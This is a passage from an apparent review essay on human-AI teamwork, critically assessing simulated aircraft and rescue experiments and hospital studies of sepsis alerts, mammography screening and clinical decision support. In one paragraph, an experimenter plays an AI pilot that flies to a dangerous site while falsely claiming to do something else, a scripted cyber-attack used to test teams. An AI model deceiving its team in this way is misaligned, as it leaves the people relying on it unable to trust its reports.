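Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to voice a doubt when it is based on information from an AI, because they are less afraid of losing face. In one example, a clinician rejects a colleague's suggestion of fluid around the heart, pointing out that the ventilator shows very shallow breaths and that the right lung sounds unclear. They also warn that if people "hide behind the technology", they may stop voicing equally valid doubts of their own. That could matter more on real wards, where hierarchy also affects who speaks.

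The evidence is stronger for doubts than for hypotheses. For hypotheses, a significant value of 3.01 in one group of teams and a non-significant 1.55 in the other do not show that the groups differ. Dividing the gap between the two values by the square root of two gives a rough test of the difference. The result is 1.0 for hypotheses, far below the 1.96 needed for significance, and 3.0 for doubts.

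The paper also gives a *p*-value of 0.012 for the *z* of 1.55, which would make the result significant, but the correct value is about 0.12. Most of the other *p*-values are slightly wrong too, apparently because they are the height of the normal curve at *z* instead of the area in its tails. Correcting these doesn't change which results are significant.

Even the result for doubts is less certain than the calculation suggests. The analysis treats events as independent although they come from 45 teams, so a few talkative teams could produce much of the pattern. Splitting at the median also groups a team just above the middle with the best team and separates it from one just below. It would be better to measure the pattern within each team and relate it to that team's score. Observers also counted doubts as speaking up only if they came after someone had consulted the AI or a colleague. This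 builds some connection between the two into the data, though it can't easily explain why the connection was stronger in the better teams.

The negative values for colleagues could arise even if asking a colleague doesn't discourage ideas, because only one event can come next after each question. If that event is often another question, other kinds of event must follow less often. Cause and effect are also unclear for the ventilator, because skilled clinicians may be better at reading its data, challenging a wrong diagnosis and treating the patient. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning some teams to discuss the AI's data aloud before settling on a diagnosis.

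### A teammate that pushes too little

The ventilator left clinicians to find the information they needed. But a teammate can "push" information by sending it unasked, instead of waiting for others to "pull" it by asking. Pulling works only if people realise there is something to ask about, so pushing matters most when something unexpected happens.

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarises three experiments in which university students flew a simulated aircraft and photographed targets. The navigator sent the pilot the route, the pilot controlled the aircraft, and the photographer asked for changes in height and speed and then reported whether the photograph was good. The three communicated by text chat.

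In the second experiment, ten teams had a synthetic pilot, built with software that models human thinking. Ten had a student pilot, and ten had a trained experimenter as the pilot, who followed a script for asking teammates for information at the right time. Teams with the experimenter performed best. Teams with the synthetic pilot performed as well overall as those with a student and handled unexpected problems equally well, but they processed targets less efficiently.

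The teams with the synthetic pilot asked for information (pulling) more than they volunteered it (pushing), and the all-human teams did more of both. Teams that pushed more also performed better and handled unexpected problems better. The synthetic pilot could ask for what it needed for its own task but barely modeled what its teammates needed. Its passivity seems to have spread to them, a process Demir and colleagues call entrainment. The scripted pilot may have had the opposite effect, but the experimenter also had more training than the students, so better timing may not explain the whole advantage.

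Demir and colleagues also measured how regularly each team's messages followed a repeating pattern. Teams with the synthetic pilot were rigid, those with a student were unstable, and those with the experimenter were in between. In three example teams, the measure was 52%, 34% and 47%. These results suggest that teams need some routine and some flexibility. But in two examples from the third experiment, a successful team scored 48% and an unsuccessful one 54%. A supervisor couldn't safely diagnose a struggling team from such small differences.

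The third experiment tested 20 teams over ten missions. An experimenter imitated the synthetic pilot, including its limited vocabulary, while the researchers introduced failures. Sometimes a display lost information, or the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what was needed. In a simulated cyber-attack, the pilot flew to a dangerous site while claiming to be doing something else.

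As the missions went on, teams sent more information without being asked and overcame more display failures, but fewer of the AI pilot's own failures. They also dealt badly with the cyber-attack. A pilot that keeps sending plausible messages may seem to be working, so its failures can be harder to notice than a missing number on a screen. The team that did best in the final mission exchanged more messages during every failure. In the unsuccessful example, the navigator sent nothing while the pilot was failing. Practice with an AI teammate may therefore improve routine work without teaching people to notice when the teammate fails.

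The scoping review *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* attributes the weaker awareness of human–AI aircraft teams partly to synthetic agents that fail to anticipate and coordinate. The synthetic pilot was much more limited than current language models, which can understand ambiguous messages and describe what each team member needs. But these models still need information about what the members are doing, and somebody has to decide when the models should interrupt.

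### When a person plays the AI

In a Wizard-of-Oz design, a person secretly plays the part of an AI system. The third aircraft experiment used this design, and so did the staged fire in which a hidden researcher controlled the robot guide. The design lets researchers study an AI that nobody has built yet, or make the AI fail at the same moment for every team. They can also study the effect of calling a teammate "AI" by changing only the label.

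In Demir and colleagues' first experiment, a student flew the aircraft in all 20 teams, but in ten of them the navigator and photographer believed that the pilot was synthetic. These teams planned less and processed targets less efficiently, yet they reported less workload and liked the pilot more. However, members of the other ten teams had seen their pilot in person, which may explain part of the difference. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) describes a fairer comparison with a teammate who was supposedly in another location. In preliminary observations, people ignored the supposedly synthetic teammate and sent it terser messages.

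Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, found a similar loss in work that depends on fast movements. Teams steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality, with one member controlling left and right, another up and down, and a third the speed. Ten teams had three participants each. Another 12 had two participants and "Alice", which they believed was an advanced AI but was an expert experimenter with an altered voice.

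Teams with Alice passed through significantly fewer rings. The gap was significant for the two smaller ring sizes, which required more precise steering, but not for the largest. Participants who worked with Alice also spoke less and pressed their controls more often, perhaps to compensate for what they saw as its shortcomings. Their trust in Alice rose over the three sessions, although the performance gap remained. By the last session, they rated its helpfulness and leadership about as highly as other teams rated their human colleague.

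Qin and colleagues suggest that reduced communication may have contributed to the worse performance. It can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was just as clear in trials where nobody was allowed to speak. Allowing people to talk freely did not significantly improve either kind of team. In this task, members may have coordinated mainly by watching how the spacecraft moved, so the result is weak evidence about teams that must share information in words.

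The study's design also makes it unclear whether the AI label caused the gap. The two kinds of team took part in separate phases. An expert played Alice using a desktop monitor and a keyboard, while the human in the same role on the all-human teams was a novice with a headset and a hand controller. The expert's skill should have helped, but two novices may learn to coordinate better with another novice who is learning at the same pace. The analysis also left out 13 of the 23 all-human teams, but only one of the 13 teams with Alice, because of technical faults or missed sessions. If the remaining all-human teams were unusually committed, the comparison was unfair. To isolate the effect of the label, the study would have needed some teams to work with the same expert, using the same equipment but introduced as a person.

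Wizard-of-Oz designs are also limited because the hidden person playing the AI can understand a vague message and notice from a colleague's voice that something is wrong. A real AI system may misunderstand the message, or answer quickly and fluently with a false statement. Researchers can script such errors, but only the ones they think of. These designs can therefore show how people treat a supposed AI in a given situation, but not how often a real system will create that situation.

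### AI advisers in a simulated rescue

Researchers tested working AI advisers on a large scale in Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a programme funded by the US military's research agency, DARPA. In its third study, teams of three searched a partly collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. A medic diagnosed and stabilised victims, an engineer cleared rubble, and a fast-moving transporter searched rooms with a sensor and carried victims out. Stabilising a critically injured victim required two people. Each team ran two 17-minute missions, each including two minutes for planning.

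The AI advisers were text programs with no avatar in the game. They could see what each player did and saw, but not the locations of undiscovered victims. The advisers had to decide when to give advice and when to withhold it, according to Huang, Freeman and colleagues in *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3*. *TRIBE* (2026) reanalyses what the teams said and distinguishes eight conditions: one for each of six AI advisers, one with a human adviser and one with no adviser.

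Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, report that even teams with a human adviser did not score significantly better than teams with none. The 13 teams that used the researchers' own AI adviser had the lowest mission scores. These teams had also done worse on tests of gaming skill beforehand, so the adviser may not have caused the low scores. It sent the fewest messages of any adviser. It had information about teamwork, such as unanswered requests, but no model of the rescue task.

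Some of the adviser's messages seem to have worked better than others. When a player kept ignoring a teammate's requests, the adviser reported it, and unanswered requests then became less frequent in 12 of 18 missions. If the message had no effect and the frequency was equally likely to rise or fall, a result at least this good would occur about one time in eight. When one player had many unanswered requests, the adviser suggested that someone help, but the problem eased in only two of 20 missions. Perhaps each player expected another to help. Pynadath and colleagues suggest instead that the advice may have been irrelevant to the team's goal, since this problem had almost no connection with the final score.

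In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) compared messages from all six advisers by content. Teams scored higher when a larger share of the messages they received contained useful information (a correlation of 0.32) or updates on the mission (0.25). They scored lower when a larger share contained encouragement (−0.24). Yet encouragement made up 30% of all messages, compared with about 3% for information and 7% for updates. One team received the message "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes.

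The correlations don't show that encouragement caused lower scores, though such repetition would distract almost anyone. An adviser may have encouraged teams that were already struggling, or had more progress to report to successful ones. The advisers also differed, as did the players' skills. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 10% of the variation in scores.

Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, analyzed each adviser separately across 232 missions and 2,067 messages. For one adviser, more reminders to mark finds on the shared map were associated with fewer markers. The reminders may have annoyed people, or the adviser may have sent more of them to teams that neglected the map. Bendell and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and warn that testing so many relationships at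 a loose threshold increases the risk of false positives.

A later ASIST study, on bomb disposal, also used working advisers and let players choose replies to the advisers' messages. It covered 1,160 games, the largest public dataset on human–AI teams at the time, according to ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024). *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) reports that a team's performance did not significantly affect its ratings of the adviser, but teams with more of the skills and traits that help with the task and with teamwork rated it higher. A hospital or rescue service therefore shouldn't judge an AI adviser by user ratings alone.

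### What to say, to whom and when

These studies suggest that messages are more useful when the team can act on them. A rescue worker can use "there is a victim in the next room" but can do little with praise. The AI also has to tell the right person. If the medic needs to know where the victim is and the AI tells only the engineer, the message helps only if the engineer passes it on. Sending everything to everyone avoids this problem but takes up three people's attention instead of one person's, which is probably worthwhile for a dangerous error.

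It is harder to decide when an AI teammate should speak. The aircraft experiments favour pushing information early, but the order of the work in them was predictable. *When May I Help You?* (2026) describes groups solving puzzles with either a reactive or a proactive robot, controlled by a language model. The proactive version also picked up on what people said to each other. Participants with experience of language models reported solving the first two puzzles faster, but only with the reactive robot. They may have been used to asking for what they wanted, and a robot that joined in uninvited may have disrupted that habit.

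An AI system could instead speak only when it detects that people misunderstand each other. In *Socratic*, Seo, Dias and colleagues (2025) built a coach that monitors two people as they work and intervenes when their understanding of the task seems to diverge. In two experiments, it significantly improved their performance with few interventions. Pynadath's adviser also intervened rarely but did not have the same success, so sending fewer messages is not enough. Seo's coach may have done better because it targets a specific misunderstanding. It still needs testing with larger teams, in which two members may misunderstand each other while a third understands the task correctly.

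Language models could also help people speak up. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) considers having a model make counterarguments and having it mediate in groups with unequal power. A model might raise an objection that a junior nurse would keep to herself. But if her colleagues hear the objection only from the model, they can't ask her what she saw at the bedside, which may be the most useful part of her objection.

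Researchers have begun to use language models in place of the human team members too. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) recreates one of the ASIST rescues, with 35 victims, and gives the simulated players much the same survey as the human ones. This makes it easy to compare hundreds of ways of timing a message. However, *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) points out that models may handle rating scales differently from people. Simulated players are also unlikely to get tired or annoyed as people do when they read the same message dozens of times. They are better suited to helping researchers choose which designs to test on people than to replacing those tests.

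### Training teams with AI

Teams can practise some of these skills in advance. The students in the aircraft experiments had to learn to write unambiguous messages because the synthetic pilot could not understand ambiguous ones. Current systems can handle more ambiguity, but in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, Shaikh and Eppich (2026) argue that clinicians should learn to ask an AI for information that only it has, question its advice and overrule it when necessary. They want training scenarios to include AI errors, so that clinicians can make the mistake of following bad advice without harming anyone.

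Shaikh and Eppich want the simulated AI to match the system on the ward in how long it takes to answer, how it expresses uncertainty and how it fails. If an instructor plays a perfectly cooperative AI, clinicians could learn to expect help that the real one doesn't give. Shaikh and Eppich also recommend a briefing on what the AI can and can't do, and a discussion afterwards of how the team responded when the AI was wrong.

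Trainers lack good ways to measure the results. Shaikh and Eppich note that established checklists for clinical teamwork assess how people work with each other, not whether they overrule an AI for good reasons. Language models may at least speed up the coding of team speech. *Integrating Virtual Reality and Large Language Models for Team-Based Non-Technical Skills Training* (2026) describes operating-room teams that trained in virtual reality while a model turned their speech into a map of who said what to whom and why. The model can misclassify a doubt as a routine question even when the map looks convincing, so trainers should compare its codes with those of human observers, as Bienefeld and colleagues compared two observers' codes.

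Researchers also do not yet know whether training with a simulated AI improves care when teams work with a real one. They could randomly assign teams either to practise with an AI that sometimes errs or to have the usual training, then test both groups several months later on errors that neither has seen. If the test included only errors from the training, people could pass by remembering them, even if they could not recognise new ones.

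## Hospital trials and outcome studies of AI in use

Simulations show how clinicians respond to an AI system when no patient can be harmed, but researchers have to follow real patients to learn whether they fare better. Few have done so. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 88 concerned diagnosis and usually measured how accurately clinicians interpreted scans or other records. Only 26 concerned treatment decisions, and four of those evaluated the AI by patient outcomes, such as asthma attacks, surgical complications or deaths.

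About 86% of the 140 studies reported results favouring human–AI teams. Strong and colleagues warn against treating this figure as a measure of clinical benefit, because a favourable result could be a shorter reading time or a clinician's approval of the software. Some of the time AI saves goes into new work, such as checking its output, dealing with false alarms and explaining it to colleagues.

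Only 57 of the studies measured trust. Of these, 41 used questionnaires or other self-reports, 17 observed what clinicians did, and six measured whether trust was calibrated, meaning that it matched the AI's correctness (some used more than one method). Most hospital studies, including most that measured trust, therefore cannot be used to test whether calibrated trust helps patients.

### Sepsis warnings and alert fatigue

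Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a good condition for studying how AI affects patients. It kills many people in hospital, and early antibiotics save lives, so a warning a few hours sooner could prevent deaths.

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, meaning it would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients and often gave false alarms.

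Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists outside tests of the same model in which the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

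The timing of the warnings may matter more than the definition. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the model used antibiotic orders as a clue. A doctor who has just ordered antibiotics learns nothing from a warning based on that order. In the ward example with 1,000 patients, this corresponds to a high *c*, meaning that the AI tends to miss the same patients as the staff.

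The same commentary reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. This is often called alert fatigue, which means that people respond less to alerts after receiving many, especially false ones. The commentary attributes the low rate to both workload and the model's failures. The rate measures reliance, not trust, and ignoring most of these alerts may have been a reasonable response to a poor model.

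Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It did better than the first version in all four. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

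| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts for each case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% | 21 |

Alerts were more reliable at MetroHealth than at Michigan because the model raised false alarms for only 4% of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis, compared with 17% of Michigan's. This outweighed the effect of sepsis being less than half as common at MetroHealth, which would otherwise have made alerts there less reliable. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital, and that it performs worse in hospitals with more complicated cases. A hospital therefore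 can't rely on another hospital's results.

The last column is high because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions for staff but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

Among the sepsis patients it caught, the second version typically warned staff 1.4 to 7.1 hours before they first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a related blood test. This suggests that it depends less on what clinicians already suspect. But staff were receiving its alerts during the study, and the alerts may have prompted some of those orders. The researchers also used antibiotics and cultures to decide who had sepsis, so the prompted orders could make the model look more accurate than it was. They did not study whether the alerts reduced deaths or whether staff trusted the alerts.

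*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory about AI and interviewed 11, using sepsis scenarios. Such opinions can help designers, but a hospital would have to compare these opinions with the same clinicians' responses to real alerts to learn whether distrust explains why people ignore them.

### Prompt responses to sepsis alerts

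Clinicians responded far more often to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which five Johns Hopkins hospitals used to detect sepsis, than to similar systems in earlier studies. When TREWS raised an alert, a physician or another senior clinician could open it, see the analysis and record whether they thought the patient had sepsis. In *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) examined 469,419 patient visits between April 2018 and March 2020. Clinicians recorded a judgement for 89% of the patients with an alert, and for 73% within three hours. In the earlier studies, they had typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts.

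Even so, of every 100 patients with sepsis, TREWS flagged 82, and clinicians confirmed the alert for only about 55.

Patients did better when clinicians confirmed the alert promptly. When a clinician confirmed it within three hours, the typical sepsis patient's first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours sooner than when clinicians dismissed or didn't answer it. A companion study by Adams and colleagues (2022) in Nature Medicine followed 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

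These comparisons don't show how much of the benefit came from TREWS. Clinicians who respond promptly to alerts may also be quicker at everything else, or less busy. More fundamentally, a clinician who confirms an alert has concluded that the patient has sepsis, and would probably order antibiotics soon even without the AI. Clinicians were also more likely to dismiss alerts about patients who lacked typical symptoms or were severely ill in other ways. Researchers can adjust for symptoms in the record, but not for everything a doctor noticed at the bedside.

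Henry and Adams also counted every alert that a physician evaluated within three hours, whether the physician confirmed or dismissed it. The first antibiotic order came 1.12 hours sooner with a prompt evaluation than without one. This benefit was about 40% smaller than when they counted only confirmed alerts, which gives some idea of how much the physician's judgment that the patient had sepsis affects the result. The broader comparison is still between attentive clinicians and less attentive ones.

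Random assignment avoids these problems because prompt and slow responders end up in both groups. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies, describes a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine learning alert or to usual care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving in the emergency department, compared with about 60% without it. This is better evidence that alerts speed up treatment, but faster treatment alone does not show that they save lives. Only three of the 11 studies measured any effect on care or patients.

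The TREWS results on antibiotic timing also leave out a possible harm. Clinicians confirmed 10,644 alerts, but only 5,388 of them concerned patients whom the researchers later classified as having sepsis. Some of the other patients may have had sepsis that the researchers' criteria missed. Others may have received a diagnosis, and perhaps antibiotics, because a clinician believed a false alarm. Hospital records don't show which of these cases involved overreliance.

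#### What made clinicians respond

Clinicians' characteristics predicted whether they answered an alert promptly better than patients' characteristics did. Clinicians in the emergency department were 22% more likely to do so, as were those who had recently dealt with another TREWS alert. Clinicians were less likely to answer after a day with many alerts, which fits with alert fatigue, and they dismissed more true alerts in the evening and at night. Henry, Adams and colleagues describe some of these patterns as forms of trust, such as trust learned through experience. But they inferred this from behaviour, and clinicians who have just used the alert may answer promptly simply because they remember where to click.

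In a separate study, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at one of the hospitals between October 2018 and April 2019. Most could not explain how TREWS differed from the simpler alert it had replaced, and some wrongly believed that it only checked whether measurements crossed fixed limits. This didn't seem to bother them. They had come to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients, reading about how researchers had tested it, and hearing a colleague or head of department recommend it.

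The recommendations are some of the clearest evidence in these studies that norms affect reliance. A clinician who sees respected colleagues answer alerts learns that people do it and approve of it. But the researchers didn't measure how often people in each department recommended TREWS, or whether the recommendations changed how many alerts their colleagues answered.

The clinicians also valued being able to check an alert by examining the patient. At their request, the designers had made TREWS wait for a sign of organ damage before alerting anyone. Alerts therefore come later than they could, but a doctor who is alerted too early may find nothing wrong, dismiss the alert and take the next one less seriously. An earlier alert could still be better if the doctor can act on it, for example by ordering another blood test.

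All 20 people interviewed worked with a system that had been popular from the start, so their answers can't show whether the same methods would win over clinicians at a hospital where most people ignore alerts.

### Alerts that bring doctors and nurses together

TREWS prompted an individual clinician for a judgement, whereas Stanford Hospital used an alert to start a conversation. Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues (2021) describe the Stanford plan in *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*. An earlier programme in several hospitals had reduced deaths without any visible change in the measured steps of care, so nobody knew why it worked. The researchers wanted to study whether communication between doctors and nurses might explain it.

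Stanford used Epic's deterioration model, which calculates a risk score every 15 minutes from 31 measurements. The model was not very accurate, with an AUC of 0.70 in a test on 6,232 hospital stays, 152 of which led to an emergency team call or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. At the threshold Stanford chose, about one in five flagged patients would need such help 6 to 18 hours later, and the model flagged only about one in five of the patients who needed it.

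The designers hid the exact score because staff might have thought a patient with a score of 80 was in more danger than one with a score of 70, even though the model couldn't reliably distinguish them. The alert gave the risk only as a one in five chance of needing urgent help. It also included instructions for clinicians to assess the patient and then meet briefly with the rest of the team to agree on the likely cause, any change in treatment and what to do if the patient got worse. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical Deterioration Prevention with AI* (2023) adds that the software could show which measurements had raised the risk, to help staff develop a shared mental model of that risk.

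Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied 9,938 patients using a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients who score just above the alert threshold with those who score just below it. The two groups are about equally ill, but only the first triggers alerts, so if they fare differently, the alert and the response to it are the likely cause. This addresses the main weakness of the TREWS comparison, because who gets the alert depends on the score rather than on a clinician's judgement.

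Among patients near the threshold, the alert programme led to a 10.4 percentage point drop in the share who needed an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or resuscitation. The study design provides little evidence about much sicker patients, or about the many patients the model missed.

It is also unclear how much patients benefited. Staff decide whether to call an emergency team, so a doctor and nurse who have already met at the bedside may handle a problem themselves instead of calling. That could be good care, or it could delay help. Hakimzada, a hospital physician who summarised the study, notes that deaths did not fall, although deaths are rarer than transfers and harder to study.

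Stanford Medicine (2024) presents the AI as a facilitator that helps doctors and nurses connect. This is plausible, but the study tested the alert and the meeting together, so the 10.4-point figure doesn't show it. The meetings may have helped, or the alert may just have prompted one doctor to look at the patient sooner. Holdsworth and colleagues had planned to send alerts to doctors alone at first and add nurses later, one unit at a time. Comparing those two stages would better show what the nurses' involvement added. The researchers also planned to examine staff text messages, count who took part in each response and interview about 20 people. With such data, they could measure communication instead of inferring it from the outcome.

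A hospital could also test the same short meetings without AI, for example by having the nurse in charge choose the patients to discuss. If those patients did as well as patients chosen with AI, the hospital would benefit more from better teamwork than from a better model.

### Mammograms: dividing the work in advance

The largest randomised evidence comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 to 10. The AI group required 44% fewer readings than the standard group.

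Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main result, the number of interval cancers, in The Lancet. These are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next appointment. Radiologists missed some of them, so this number is closer to a safety outcome than the number of cancers found at screening. There were 82 among 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per thousand) and 93 among 52,872 in the standard group (1.76 per thousand). The difference could easily be due to chance, since the true effect of AI could be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial met its aim of showing that the AI group did not do much worse.

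Radiologists in the AI group also found 338 cancers at screening, compared with 262 in the standard group, with almost no increase in false alarms. Yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 76 extra cancers found at screening would probably have turned up at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Longer follow-up can help distinguish these possibilities and is needed to show whether fewer women die.

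The MASAI trial didn't measure radiologists' trust, so one can only infer how they relied on the AI. In the laboratory, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when an AI gave them wrong suggestions about mammograms. If low AI scores had made radiologists in MASAI careless, interval cancers should have increased, because only one radiologist read most of the low-scoring mammograms. Interval cancers didn't increase by much, if at all. This may be because the AI made few serious mistakes or because radiologists kept looking carefully.

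MASAI also differs from most experiments on AI advice because its designers decided in advance which cases needed a second person. Vaccaro and colleagues recommended studying this kind of division of work. Radiologists in MASAI still made the final decision, but they didn't have to judge case by case how much help they needed.

### Getting clinicians to act on advice

Penda Health, which runs a chain of private primary care clinics in Kenya, changed how often clinicians acted on an AI's warnings, and its rollout did not depend on software alone. Its tool, AI Consult, used a language model to review the clinician's notes during a visit. The tool showed green for no concerns, yellow for advice and red for a possible serious error, and left the decision to the clinician.

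*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. The share was about the same in the other group, whose clinicians did not see the warnings. Penda then had experienced colleagues coach the clinicians who had the tool, gave them figures on how they used it and rewarded good use. The share fell to about 20% in their group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

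This is good evidence that a rollout can change behaviour, because a general improvement in care would have affected both groups. It doesn't show which part of the rollout worked. A colleague's coaching can create a norm of taking red warnings seriously, while measurement and rewards can make clinicians worry about how they look to managers. When the AI is wrong, a clinician who has learned from a colleague how to judge a warning may reject it, but one whose boss counts red warnings has a reason to make it disappear.

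Physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the AI. They judged the written records, so part of the improvement could reflect better notes. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say later that they felt better. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, which makes a difference hard to detect, but the study did not show that fewer errors led to better health. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which made the underlying model, so independent replication would be valuable.

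Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, examined Penda's use of AI decision support in an earlier period, from February to October 2024. They combined usage data from every consultation with information from 42 staff, including 26 clinical officers and 10 clinic managers. This design is useful for studying norms because researchers can use the usage data to find clinics where clinicians consult the AI much more than those elsewhere, then use interviews to explore whether a manager or colleague influenced the difference.

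### Use that fades during a shift

Doctors who are initially willing to use an AI system may stop, even when its advice is good. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, describes a four-week trial, published in Nature Medicine, of SHAKED, a decision support system built from several language models. The trial included 1,138 patients in two units of a busy emergency department, and only one unit had the AI. Experts considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, yet the share of doctors using the system fell from 68% to 30% during the trial. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

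Doctors also used it less as each shift went on, and the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour. If a doctor opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, and the odds kept falling at that rate, the share would be about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil attributes this to exhaustion, but hours on shift are only a rough measure of fatigue. Late in a shift, doctors may have more patients waiting, or may be looking after people whose treatment they have already decided on. Tired doctors may also find it easier to follow familiar routines than to read another opinion. Measuring how busy the department was and how tired doctors felt would help separate these explanations and choose a remedy. Tired doctors need rest, but a department with too many patients needs more staff or software that takes less time to use.

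Lost trust can't explain the pattern by itself, since doctors would have to lose trust every shift and regain it before the next. They also remained selective, with about three times the odds of using the AI when they were consulting radiology, perhaps because it was worth the effort for harder decisions. Clinicians using TREWS similarly dismissed more true alerts in the evening and at night. Hospitals that test an AI only during the day may therefore overestimate how much it will help when staff are busiest.

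The researchers found no harm, but they could have missed some. One inappropriate output in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. Even if all 1,138 patients had been in the unit with AI, a serious harm affecting one in 400 could have gone unseen by chance. The trial also became less able to detect harm or benefit as doctors stopped opening the software.

### Does using AI erode skill?

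Doctors who use an AI constantly may stop practising the skills they need to work without it. Some clinicians who used TREWS worried about this. One, who said "I've seen it happen," told Henry, Kornfield and colleagues that many clinicians would soon let software decide for them and stop examining patients properly.

The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that began using such a system in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of six percentage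 points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the true drop could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

This fits Bainbridge's argument that people lose skills they don't practise. But the study was observational, and the centres were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Endoscopists may have been tired or had less time for each patient. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. If AI helps people find adenomas, as many trials suggest, then either the later patients had fewer of them or something besides the lack of AI was making the endoscopists less effective.

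Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and looked less actively when working without AI. In that case, a reminder or a few days without AI might be enough to restore their performance, while a real loss of skill would take longer to reverse. The researchers didn't measure the doctors' attention or trust, so they couldn't tell whether the doctors had lost skill or were looking less actively.

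Strong and colleagues found that the studies in their review rarely mentioned deskilling and had not systematically followed clinicians over time to test for it. A better study would randomly assign endoscopists, rather than patients, to work with or without AI for a year, and then have all of them work without it. A third group could switch the AI off one day a week, to test Bainbridge's suggestion that operators need regular hands-on practice.

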